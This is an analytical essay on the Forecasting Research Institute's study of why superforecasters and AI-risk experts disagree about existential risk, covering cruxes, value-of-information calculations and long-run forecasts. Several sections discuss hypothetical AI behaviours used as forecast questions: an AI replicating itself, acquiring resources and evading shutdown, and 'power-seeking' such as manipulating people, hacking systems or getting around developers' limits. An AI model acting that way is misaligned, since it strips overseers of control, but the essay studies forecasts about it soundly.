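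Karger defends the forecasts on more practical grounds. Politicians who hold hearings on AI already assume that the risk is big enough to matter, but they rarely say how big. Published forecasts give them a starting point, and someone who disagrees can say by how much and why. Karger compares the forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. He says that both the experts and the superforecasters may be wrong, and he doesn't claim that the truth lies between them.

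In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked on the 2023 study with Rosenberg and Karger, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress, and that they work well alongside scenarios and other descriptions of the future. Hickman worked at the time for Metaculus, a forecasting website with an interest in the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects, but they disagree with Hickman about whether success on those questions is any evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

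Both sides could use the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows that people interpret numbers very differently, since 15% is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. But without the number, all three could have called themselves optimists and believed that they agreed. The comparison is also a little awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since it implies that they have a rough figure in mind, around 0.015%.

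Harford makes a different objection, that a forecast can be accurate and still not help. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Harford doubts that swapping estimates of doom is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. His doubt is fair for many public exchanges, but the FRI studies paid people to explain their numbers and argue about them. Blake and Wesley found out from their numbers that they could agree about weak safeguards and still be far apart on the danger.

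### When 1% and 25% lead to different decisions

Gus wrote that the skeptics regarded a 1% risk as high. Another skeptic thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Karger has suggested that people whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold might still support the same sensible measures, such as making AI companies liable for harm. FRI had not tested this, although both groups in the 2022 tournament wanted to spend a large share of any new money on AI.

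Whether the skeptic was right depends on how much harm the policy does. Sixty percent of humanity is about 4.8 billion people, so a 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 48 million lives, and a 25% chance is an expected loss of 1.2 billion. Suppose a policy cuts the risk by a tenth. It saves 4.8 million lives on average if the risk is 1%, and 120 million if it is 25%. If the policy does as much harm as 100,000 deaths, perhaps by slowing medical research a little, it is worth adopting either way. If it is a long halt to AI development that does as much harm as 10 million deaths, it is worth adopting at 25% but not at 1%.

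The costs in this example are invented, but the problem occurs in real research. Rodriguez mentioned a study by the researcher Matt Clancy on whether faster scientific progress is good for humanity. Its results depended heavily on whether he used the experts' or the superforecasters' forecasts. Karger advises trying both in such cases. A conclusion that holds at both 0.3% and 3% is fairly safe, but people should be less confident if it changes.

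Narayanan and Kapoor worry that calculations of extinction risk can be used to justify anything. When people count all the generations that extinction would prevent, even a tiny probability outweighs every other concern. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Much like Karger, they recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and that would help even if the risk were negligible.

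They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting beneath the essay asks how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk, and adds that policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high. Both points seem right. Someone who says the probability is unknown has no more reason to act as if it were 0.01% than as if it were 10%.

Another comment argues that AI risk has no obvious "do nothing" case to measure from, a problem that a better forecast would not solve. An estimate of asteroid risk can assume that nobody tries to deflect an asteroid. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Several skeptics gave low estimates partly because they expected governments and companies to respond to the danger. A government that used those estimates to justify doing nothing would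 remove one of the reasons for them.

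## Would events before 2030 settle it?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to use it, so the 2023 study also collected forecasts that could be checked much sooner, mostly by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know whether skeptics and concerned participants disagreed about the end of the century only because they disagreed about the next few years. If so, the two groups should give similar estimates of the long-term risk once both assume the same near-term events.

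### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and FRI also considered some that AI experts had proposed for another of its projects. Every two weeks the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising ideas into quick forecasting questions, until they had 33. The four in-depth questions covered tests of dangerous abilities in AI systems, two AI disasters of increasing size, US regulation, and economic growth above 15% a year by 2070. FRI received 647 sets of forecasts, of the 814 possible if all 22 people had answered all 37 questions.

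For each question, participants gave the chance of a "yes" and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was yes. FRI already had their overall estimate, and it could work out their estimate for a "no" from the other three numbers:

estimate now = P(yes) × estimate if yes + P(no) × estimate if no

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would put the risk at 28% if it did. Those cases contribute 0.35 × 28, or 9.8 points, to her 20%. The other 10.2 points must come from the 65% of cases where it doesn't, so her estimate in those cases has to be 10.2 ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%.

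A conditional estimate like Alice's 28% can reflect what an event would indicate about the risk, whether or not the event would change it. A strict new law on AI might reduce the danger, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become frightening enough to make legislators act. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took this kind of evidence into account. Someone who would be more worried after the law passed may therefore still think it a good law.

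### Measuring what an answer is worth

Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own estimate. FRI measures each possible change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the improvement in log score that someone expects from using the new estimate instead of the old one, if the new one is right. For a new estimate n and an old estimate m, with logarithms to base 10:

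KL(n, m) = n × log(n/m) + (1 − n) × log((1 − n)/(1 − m))

VOI is the average of the two possible changes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

VOI = P(yes) × KL(estimate if yes, estimate now) + P(no) × KL(estimate if no, estimate now)

The divergence is 0.00797 for Alice's change from 20% to 28% and 0.00267 for her change from 20% to 15.7%. Her VOI is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

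FRI compares that number with the VOI of the best possible question, which is to ask an infallible oracle whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Alice expects a 20% chance that the oracle says yes, which would raise her estimate to 100%, and an 80% chance that it says no, which would lower it to zero. The VOI of that question is 0.2 × log(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log(1/0.8), or 0.217. The VOI of Alice's actual question is 2.1% of this, which FRI calls its percent of maximum. That is about as good as the questions that the concerned group found most useful.

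People who are nearly certain can learn little, even from an oracle that reveals the answer. The oracle's value of information (VOI) is 0.244 for someone at 25%, the median concerned participant's starting estimate, and only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, the median skeptic's. Comparing the two groups' raw VOI would therefore make almost every question look useless for skeptics.

FRI chose a logarithmic measure because it thought that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. KL divergence only partly reflects this, since it still counts the second move as almost nine times as large, compared with 900 times for squared differences. As a percent of maximum, the order reverses, with 4.9% for the move from 0.1% to 0.2% and 0.8% for the move from 15% to 18%.

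At least half of the concerned participants had a question on the list that was worth 5% or more of the oracle's answer to them, and at least half of the skeptics had one worth nearly 10%. A skeptic who put the risk at 1% would get about 10% from a question with a 20% chance of a "yes" that would raise their estimate to 3.4%, and a "no" that would lower it to 0.4%. But the best question differed from person to person. Of the questions with 2030 deadlines, the best for the concerned group as a whole was worth 2.4% of the oracle's answer to its median member, and the best for the skeptics was worth 1.2% to theirs. Both were about whether people the group already trusted would change their minds.

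### What participants said they would do

The table gives each group's median forecasts for eight of the questions, which are shortened here. "Risk" is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Skeptics: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
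| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Top superforecasters give a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
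| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 26% | 21% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

FRI took each median separately, so a group's figures for "yes" and "no" need not average out to its overall estimate. For every event in the table, the concerned group's estimate is at least 20 times the skeptics', whether the groups assume the event happens or not. Disagreement about whether these events will happen by 2030 therefore explains little of the gap.

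The groups also disagreed widely about whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release, but the answer would not change the median estimate of either group. The concerned group put the chance at 80% and the skeptics put it at 10%. This was one of six questions with a VOI of zero for the median member of both groups. Another was whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year. More than half of the participants in each group thought growth had no clear bearing on the danger, and some pointed out that 4% would be unremarkable, since the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

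A zero can also result from how the question is worded. Both sides thought instrumental convergence mattered a great deal, yet neither group's median forecast would change if researchers published four peer-reviewed examples of it by 2030. Ume, a concerned participant, thought such examples would be easy to produce. Gus, a skeptic, had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. Wesley said everything depended on who judged what counted, and called the forecast "essentially meaningless".

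Some events would change estimates a lot but were too unlikely to have much value of information (VOI). Two AI disasters of growing size would have raised the skeptics' median risk estimate to 1.3%, but the skeptics gave this only a 0.25% chance, so the question had 0.01% of the maximum VOI for the median skeptic.

Other events would have changed only one group's estimate. An accepted solution to alignment would have cut the concerned group's median risk estimate to 2%, which made it one of that group's five most valuable questions for 2030. Both groups put the chance of a solution at 5%, but it would not have changed the skeptics' estimate, because they had never put much weight on the theoretical problem.

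### A limit on how far skeptics can expect to move

The skeptics' small expected changes may look like stubbornness, but arithmetic forces most of this on them. A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% gives a probability r to holding an estimate of 1% or more in 2030. Those cases alone add at least r × 1% to the average, and the other cases cannot add less than zero, so

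r × 1% ≤ 0.1%, which means r ≤ 10%

The chance can be as high as 10% only if the skeptic expects their estimate to fall to exactly zero in every other case. By the same reasoning, the skeptic's chance of later agreeing with the concerned group's final median of 20% is at most 0.5%.

The rule is far looser for a concerned forecaster who expects to become less worried. Someone who puts the risk at 25% can consistently give up to a 76% chance of later putting it at 1% or less, if they would be certain of catastrophe in the remaining cases. A consistent skeptic, however, cannot expect the evidence of the next few years to persuade them, even if they are willing to be persuaded.

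One skeptic in the project started with an estimate of 0.000001%. On a call, the skeptic guessed that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that number, almost certainly upward. The skeptic then realized that expecting to raise the estimate later meant it was already too low, raised it tenfold, and later raised it again to 0.0001%.

### Which answers would bring two people together

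VOI concerns one person, and a question can be informative for two people without bringing them any closer. FRI therefore also calculated value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. To measure the disagreement between estimates a and b, FRI adds the KL divergence from a to b and the one from b to a. After some cancelling, the sum is

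disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds ratio)

so it depends on the gap in probability as well as the ratio of the odds. VOD is the disagreement now, minus the average disagreement after the answer. For the chance of a "yes", FRI takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds. If VOD is positive, the pair should end up closer together, and FRI calls the question a convergent crux. If it is negative, they should end up further apart, and the question is a divergent crux.

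In FRI's illustration of a strong crux, one person puts the risk at 60% and is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The other puts the risk at 1% and gives AGI a 1% chance, but agrees that the risk would be 60% if AGI arrived. Their disagreement is 1.28 now. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it did not. Their combined forecast gives AGI a 50% chance, so the expected disagreement after learning whether it arrives is about 0.77, which is 40% lower than now.

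Nothing the participants found came close to that. The next table gives each question's VOI for the median member of each group and its VOD for the median of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, both as percentages of the maximum.

| Question | VOI, concerned | VOI, skeptics | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication, resources and evading shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
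| War between major powers | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| Technology able to cause extinction | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| Disabling a power-seeking AI | 0.38% | 0.04% | 2.01% |
| Famous problem in mathematics | 0.29% | 0.00% | −1.64% |
| AI beats superforecasters | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.74% |
| US growth of 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |

Small differences in these rankings mean little. When FRI repeatedly redrew its groups of 11 at random, the concerned group's top questions mostly kept their places, but the order of the skeptics' lower-ranked questions was mostly noise.

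The answer to a policy question can push the two groups further apart. FRI asked whether the United States would adopt at least four of the 12 ideas for AI policy that Luke Muehlhauser had published through Open Philanthropy. All the concerned participants would be less worried if it did, and most of them thought it likely, with a median of 65%. The median skeptic gave it 15%. The concerned participants had therefore already allowed for policies that the skeptics did not expect. If the skeptics are right, the concerned group will become more worried, while the skeptics' level of worry will stay the same. The question's VOD was −7.1%. A question brings the groups closer together when the outcome skeptics expect would reassure the concerned group.

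### Blake, Yael and the best crux

The most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs was whether, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. That count combines the quick and in-depth versions of the question. The next best question was the most convergent for seven pairs.

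Rosenberg and colleagues work through the figures for Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

| | Blake | Yael | Odds ratio | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 148 | 0.493 |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 199 | 0.696 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 123 | 0.401 |

At their combined 22.2% chance of a "yes", the expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. This is 5.4% below the present 0.493, which matches Rosenberg and colleagues' 5.35% within rounding.

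They also write that the pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points would shrink to 21.48 points on average. That figure seems to come from taking 5.35% off 22.7, but the 5.35% applies to the logarithmic measure. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, so the answer would narrow the gap by about one point on average instead of 1.2.

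A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael's estimate would rise by nearly eight percentage points and Blake's by 0.02. All the expected convergence comes from a "no", which would lower Yael's estimate somewhat and barely change Blake's. Even then, Yael's odds would be 123 times Blake's.

The 5% also depends on averaging Blake's and Yael's estimates of how likely a "yes" is. The expected disagreement falls by nearly 10% if we use Blake's estimate of 15%, but doesn't fall at all if we use Yael's 31.5%. So Yael could agree to the test and reasonably not expect it to bring them any closer.

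Not everyone resembled this pair. A "yes" would raise Gus's estimate from 0.5% to 5%. It would raise that of Kim, another skeptic, from 0.02% to 5%, because an AI that could spread like a computer virus might need only one mistake to get loose. Gus gave the event a 3.5% chance and Kim gave it 0.1%. Multiplying each chance by 5% shows that about a third of Gus's total risk, and a quarter of Kim's, comes from futures where evaluators make this finding. A "yes" would bring these two much closer to most of the concerned group, an effect that Blake's figures do not show. Rosenberg and colleagues put the median skeptic's estimate after a "yes" at 1% in their main results but 0.25% in an appendix, so the typical effect is uncertain.

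A "yes" would move Ume in the other direction, from 60% down to 3%. Ume doubted that anyone would dare to run such a test on a powerful system, and thought that a system that openly showed these abilities would probably be aligned. Ume gave a "yes" only a 6% chance, so a "no" by 2030 would raise Ume's estimate slightly, to about 64%, while it would reassure Yael.

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much the concerned group should expect the skeptics to learn, by combining the skeptics' conditional estimates with the concerned group's probabilities for each event. Calculated this way, the median value of this question to the skeptics is about 120 times as high as when calculated using the skeptics' own probabilities. The researchers suggest that one side could bet that the other will be more surprised than it expects.

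No single question could reasonably have done much better, because two people who knew of a question likely to end their disagreement would already disagree less. Several answers together might do more, but FRI did not ask for estimates that assumed two or more events at once. Adding up the percentages would be wrong, since an AI that can evade shutdown is probably also good at other things on the list.

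### Mathematics: a "yes" that was worth little

One of the eight events in the table has already happened. FRI asked whether by 2030 an AI system would be responsible for solving an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, an open Millennium Prize Problem, or the Collatz conjecture. An AI counted as responsible if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judged that prompting it had identified the key pieces of the solution.

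On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls it the most classical and compelling of the prize problems. Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The next day the communities behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, certified that the proof was correct (Faisal, 2026, *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*).

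The wording doesn't require the AI to have worked alone. In Alpöge's account, which MoveTheNeedle.news summarizes in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That meets the condition unless the panel takes an unusually strict view of "key pieces". The Clay institute doesn't need to pay the prize, because FRI asked only about a solution.

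In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* that a staff member had asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding result on how many of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function must fit the hypothesis. Harrison Dupré writes that OpenAI announced in September that an AI model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, and that this led to a dispute over credit.

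The median concerned participant had given the event a 10% chance and the median skeptic 20%, so it should have surprised both groups. But their own conditional forecasts imply that it should hardly change their estimates of the risk. The skeptics' median was 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no", and the concerned group's was 20% after a "yes" and 23.8% after a "no". FRI did not collect detailed reasons for its quick questions, so it is unclear why some concerned participants would become less worried.

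Participants might reasonably change their estimates by more than they said they would, because they considered a solution at any time before 2030, and a solution in 2026 is stronger evidence of rapid progress than one in December 2029. But anyone who now says that the proof shows AI to be far more dangerous, or that it makes no difference, can compare that reaction with how much participants expected in 2023 to change their estimates.

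### Forecasting skill: nobody can answer until 2030

FRI's question about forecasting specifies a contest in 2030, so it will stay open until then, however well AI systems forecast in the meantime. An AI system and ten superforecasters would each answer the same 100 questions. Half would concern things with a long statistical record, such as the price of oil or the number of flu cases, and half would concern things without one, such as who will win a close mayoral election in a small town. The AI would have to get a better Brier score than the team's median forecast.

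The system can win by any margin, so one as good as the team would have roughly an even chance of winning. With only 100 questions, a few lucky forecasts could decide a close contest. A narrow "yes" should change people's estimates less than a decisive one, but FRI's participants had to give one estimate covering both.

The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 26% if an AI outdid superforecasters at forecasting and 21% if none did. The skeptics' medians were 0.20% and 0.10%. The skeptics' VOI on this question was still zero, because at least half of those who answered would not change their estimate.

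### Shutdown after power-seeking: a dispute about wording

The shutdown question is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system of their own that cost at least $10 million to develop, after it has shown "power-seeking behavior" at least once. FRI counts an AI as power-seeking if it acquires a large amount of computing power on its own initiative, takes over a bank account, tries to manipulate people into acting for it, breaks into the controls of a factory, interferes with weapons, hacks other systems, spreads copies of itself, or takes steps to get around its developers' or users' attempts to limit its activities.

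That last item is very broad. An agent that works around a restriction to finish an ordinary task would seem to qualify, even if it isn't seeking power. The word "after" is also loose, since it doesn't require that developers disable the system because of what it did. Companies regularly retire old models when they have better ones, so a routine retirement could count if the model had once misbehaved in this way. "Disable" might also cover stopping a single agent while the model behind it stays in use.

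On this reading, the event is easy to bring about and is weak evidence of danger. A stricter judge would count the event only if a company withdrew an expensive model because it had tried to gain power. People who accept the same facts could therefore disagree about whether the event happened, and FRI named no panel to decide.

Participants had to imagine what kind of event would produce a "yes". Alex Lawsen, who commented on the report, suggested that someone who already thinks AI is dangerous will picture an alarming event, while someone who doesn't will picture one that only technically counts. They could then give different conditional estimates even if they would react the same way to the same event. The concerned group's median risk was 30% after a "yes" and 17.8% after a "no", while the skeptics' rose only from 0.12% to 0.20%. Part of that contrast may come from the groups imagining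 different events.

### Replication: the most important "no" is four years away

The question that mattered most to Blake and Yael is better defined. A "yes" requires credible evidence that METR or a similar project has shown that an AI has three abilities, either in real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. The AI must be able to make detailed, workable plans for copying itself without human help, get the money, computers or other resources this requires, and resist attempts to switch it off outside a controlled environment. If several projects reach different conclusions, a panel will decide what most of them concluded.

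A system that could do only two of these things would not be enough, nor would an alarming incident unless an evaluator drew the full conclusion from it. Zoe and Stella, both concerned participants, expected evading shutdown to be the hardest part. Zoe pointed out that companies that rent out computing power keep extensive logs, so an AI evading shutdown would probably have to hack into other machines and hide there.

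Skeptics worried that the question could resolve "yes" too easily. Blake thought evaluators might pressure a model into behavior it would never show unprompted, and Eve thought safety organizations had strong incentives to report that a system had passed the threshold. James gave further reasons not to be alarmed by a "yes": the abilities might be barely present, the question did not require the AI to harm anyone or improve itself, and the finding would probably make people work harder on safeguards.

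The question closes on 31 December 2030. A finding could settle it as a "yes" on any day before then, but it can be settled as a "no" only at the deadline. A "no", rather than a "yes", would narrow the gap between Blake and Yael. In that case, Yael has committed to moving from 22.9% to 19.4%, and Blake from 0.20% to 0.196%.

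## A shorter or a longer wait for the same dangers

The answers to the 2030 questions from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) would do little to bring the skeptics and the concerned participants together. The two groups might still agree about what AI will eventually do and disagree only about how long it will take. If so, a skeptic's tiny estimate of the risk by 2100 would reflect an expectation of slow change more than a belief that AI is safe. At the suggestion of a participant in the 2023 study, FRI surveyed all the participants on what they expected from AI by 2100, 2200 and 3023.

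Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned participants' was 88%. FRI called this "powerful AI" and planned to count it as achieved when more than 60% of a panel of US economists agreed that it existed.

### Harm over a thousand years

FRI then asked for the chance that AI would do severe harm in each of three periods, counting six outcomes as severe harm. In the first three, people use AI to cause human extinction, an AI causes it intentionally, or it results from an accident or side effect. In the fourth, the world's population falls to less than half its 2023 level. In the other two, people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10, either because people use AI to do great harm, such as running a surveillance state, or because AI lowers well-being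 without anyone intending it. The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

| Chance of at least one of the six harms | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The bottom row implies that the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance of severe harm within the thousand years and the median skeptic saw a 30% chance. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6%. This doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake, because the medians of separate answers need not add up to the median total. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal each see a 20% total chance of harm. Ann splits it equally between the first two periods, Ben between the first and the last, and Cal between the last two. The median for each period is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%, although everyone's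 total is 20%.

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the skeptics spread their probability more evenly over the thousand years than the concerned group did, but the last period is 823 years long. If a world that reached 2200 unharmed kept facing a 12% risk every century, its chance of harm by 3023 would be about 65%. The skeptics' medians imply about 25%. The skeptics therefore also expected the danger to shrink, though later than the concerned group did.

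The closeness of 30% and 40% is less impressive than it looks, because the groups had different harms in mind. These are their medians for separate outcomes by 2100, with well-being again measured in the median country:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
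| Population falls below half its 2023 level | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, through human misuse of AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being below 4, without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |
| Well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but does not come into wide use | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The skeptics' medians for the six harms, shown in the first six rows, add up to 7.6%, the same as their direct answer. Extinction makes up less than a hundredth of that total, and most of it comes from worlds in which people survive but rate their lives very low. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5%, about two-thirds of which is extinction, while their direct answer was 35%. FRI did not ask for this breakdown for periods after 2100, so nobody knows what kinds of harm make up the skeptics' 12% and 20% for those periods.

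*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, an article by 80,000 Hours, the careers organization that interviewed Karger, describes the skeptics' 30% as a chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes". Readers could take this to mean that skeptics expect mass death, only later. The survey doesn't support that reading for the years before 2100 and leaves it open for the years after.

The concerned participants also thought it nearly three times as likely as the skeptics did that people in the median country would rate their lives above 8. They expected AI to transform the world, for better or worse. The skeptics gave the most probability to well-being between 4 and 8, the range that includes the present. The skeptics' four medians for well-being exclude one of the 11 skeptics, whose answers FRI discarded after finding an error in its own wording.

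### The year 2450

FRI also asked when, if ever, participants expected AI to displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". For this to count, AI would have to hold at least as much power over people as people held over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Some participants said this wouldn't necessarily be a bad outcome.

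The skeptics' date is not very reliable. Three of the 11 answered "never", which suggests they thought the change was less than 50% likely to ever happen. In such a small group, the median depends on the one or two middle answers, so a couple of different answers could have moved it by centuries.

The date is still puzzling, since the skeptics were 90% confident of powerful AI by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues studied the skeptics' written explanations and held three follow-up calls to find out what they expected to happen in between. Skeptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people after AI had mastered 95% of mental work, and compared this with the slow progress of self-driving cars. They also cited Moravec's paradox, that abstract reasoning is easier for machines than the physical skills people take for granted, and thought AI would need those skills to control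 resources. They thought AI might also run out of useful training data. Two skeptics said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sights and sounds as people do, because they thought it could learn only so much from text.

Other skeptics doubted that people would use powerful AI widely even if it existed, because it might cost too much or governments might decide against it. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Skeptics also described futures in which AI remains a tool like the internet, in which people or other AIs keep it under control, or in which people and AI gradually merge so that neither displaces the other. In another future, AI causes a disaster that kills many people, and the survivors recover and then control AI or refuse to build it.

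The concerned group expected a much quicker transition. Ume thought developers could reach superintelligent AI by cleverly combining existing methods if computing power kept growing, whereas Gus expected them to need new conceptual breakthroughs. 80,000 Hours reports the same contrast from Karger's research, in which skeptics tend to see change as gradual and concerned experts anticipate more abrupt shifts.

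Delays in adoption and a long tail of difficult tasks could explain a lag of decades, but they are a weak explanation for one of 350 years. Doubt about whether the change will ever happen can explain more. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 45% chance that AI displaces humans by 2150, a 10% chance that it does so in the following thousand years, and a 45% chance that it never does. The cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until about halfway through those thousand years, so the skeptic would give a date in the 2600s. A date of 2450 may therefore reflect several skeptics' belief that AI might never displace humans, rather than a forecast of 350 years of slow progress. Rosenberg and colleagues call their own explanation preliminary and list the lag among the questions for further research.

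### Growth above 15% a year

Skeptics and concerned participants also disagreed about how quickly AI would change the economy. FRI asked whether, in any year up to 2070, world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15%. The record at the time was $84.6 trillion in 2019, in 2015 dollars, so the next record would have had to pass $97.3 trillion to count. Because each year is compared with the previous record, an ordinary recovery from a recession does not count. An economy growing 15% a year would double in about five years.

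The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic gave it 2%. The lowest forecast in the concerned group was 15% and the highest among the skeptics was 11.2%, so the two ranges did not overlap.

Xander, in the concerned group, thought a shortage of inventors had always held back growth. For most of history, a larger population produced more inventions, which provided the resources for an even larger one. He thought this loop had weakened in the 1960s and that AI could restart it, because a company can build data centers for more digital minds much faster than people can raise a new generation.

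Kim, a skeptic, replied that many technologies help to improve themselves without causing explosive growth. Trucks deliver truck parts, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. If a 10% improvement leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain levels off at about 20%. Growth explodes only if each improvement leads to a larger one. Dean, another skeptic, added that data centers take a lot of time and resources to build.

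The groups seem to disagree about more than pace, since otherwise they should agree about the danger once they both assume very fast growth. Ten of the 22 participants thought that such growth would raise the risk of an existential catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. In the concerned group, five expected a higher risk and six a lower one. Among the skeptics, five expected a higher risk, two a lower one and four no difference.

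Vincent and Stella, both concerned participants, show how the same event can point in opposite directions:

| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of growth above 15% by 2070 | 35% | 52% |
| Risk if it happens | 60% | 1% |
| Risk if it does not | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| Risk now, implied by the rows above | 30% | 10% |

Vincent thought that AI capable of such growth would have a lot in common with AI capable of destroying the world. Stella pointed to FRI's rule that output produced by AI outside human control would not count. So a "yes" would mean that people had built extremely powerful AI and kept control of it. Stella thought a later catastrophe would then require something unusual, such as a newer system that defeated all the methods that had worked before. Vincent's odds are now about four times Stella's. If the growth happened, they would be almost 150 times Stella's, as far apart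 as those of Blake and Yael, who were on opposite sides of the main debate.

Part of this split comes from the wording, and FRI could remove that part by counting all output, whoever controls the AI. Xander's reason would still apply. Xander thought growth this fast would almost certainly mean AI had already surpassed people, so if it happened and humanity survived the year, that would be encouraging and would lower Xander's estimate to perhaps 25%. Flint, a skeptic, saw no link in either direction, because Flint thought that extinction would come from serious misalignment and that growth was little evidence about that.

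To the median concerned participant, the answer would be worth about 8.9% as much as the oracle's, and more than three times as much as the answer to any question with a 2030 deadline. But it would probably not bring the two sides together, since FRI calculated that it would increase the typical pair's disagreement by about 5%. If the growth happened, the median skeptic would put the risk at 0.5% and the median concerned participant at 26%. The concerned participant's odds would still be 70 times the skeptic's, even though both would be assuming the kind of fast change that the concerned group expects.

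### How much of the gap is timing

Some skeptics gave low estimates partly because of the 2100 deadline. James told Stella that they would see the risk very differently if the question covered the next few centuries, because it would take time for people to build superintelligent AI and for it to become misaligned, and killing everyone would take longer still. Another skeptic raised their estimate from 0.1% partly because they noticed that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220.

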